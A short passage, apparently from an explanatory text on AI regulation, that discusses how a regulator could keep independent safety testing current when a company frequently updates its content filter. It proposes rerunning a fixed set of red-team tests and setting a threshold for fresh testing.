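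The change may be worth making, because it helps many students and doctors. But all the regulator's reports describe the old filter, and the company can still truthfully advertise that independent teams tested its safeguards. Requiring a full new test after each update would make weekly updates impossible. The regulator could instead make the company rerun a fixed set of the private teams' tests after any change to a safeguard, and send the institute the results before releasing the new version. If the share of dangerous requests that get through rises by more than an agreed amount, the private teams would test the system again. The company will want that amount to be large, and will have better data than anyone else to support its case.
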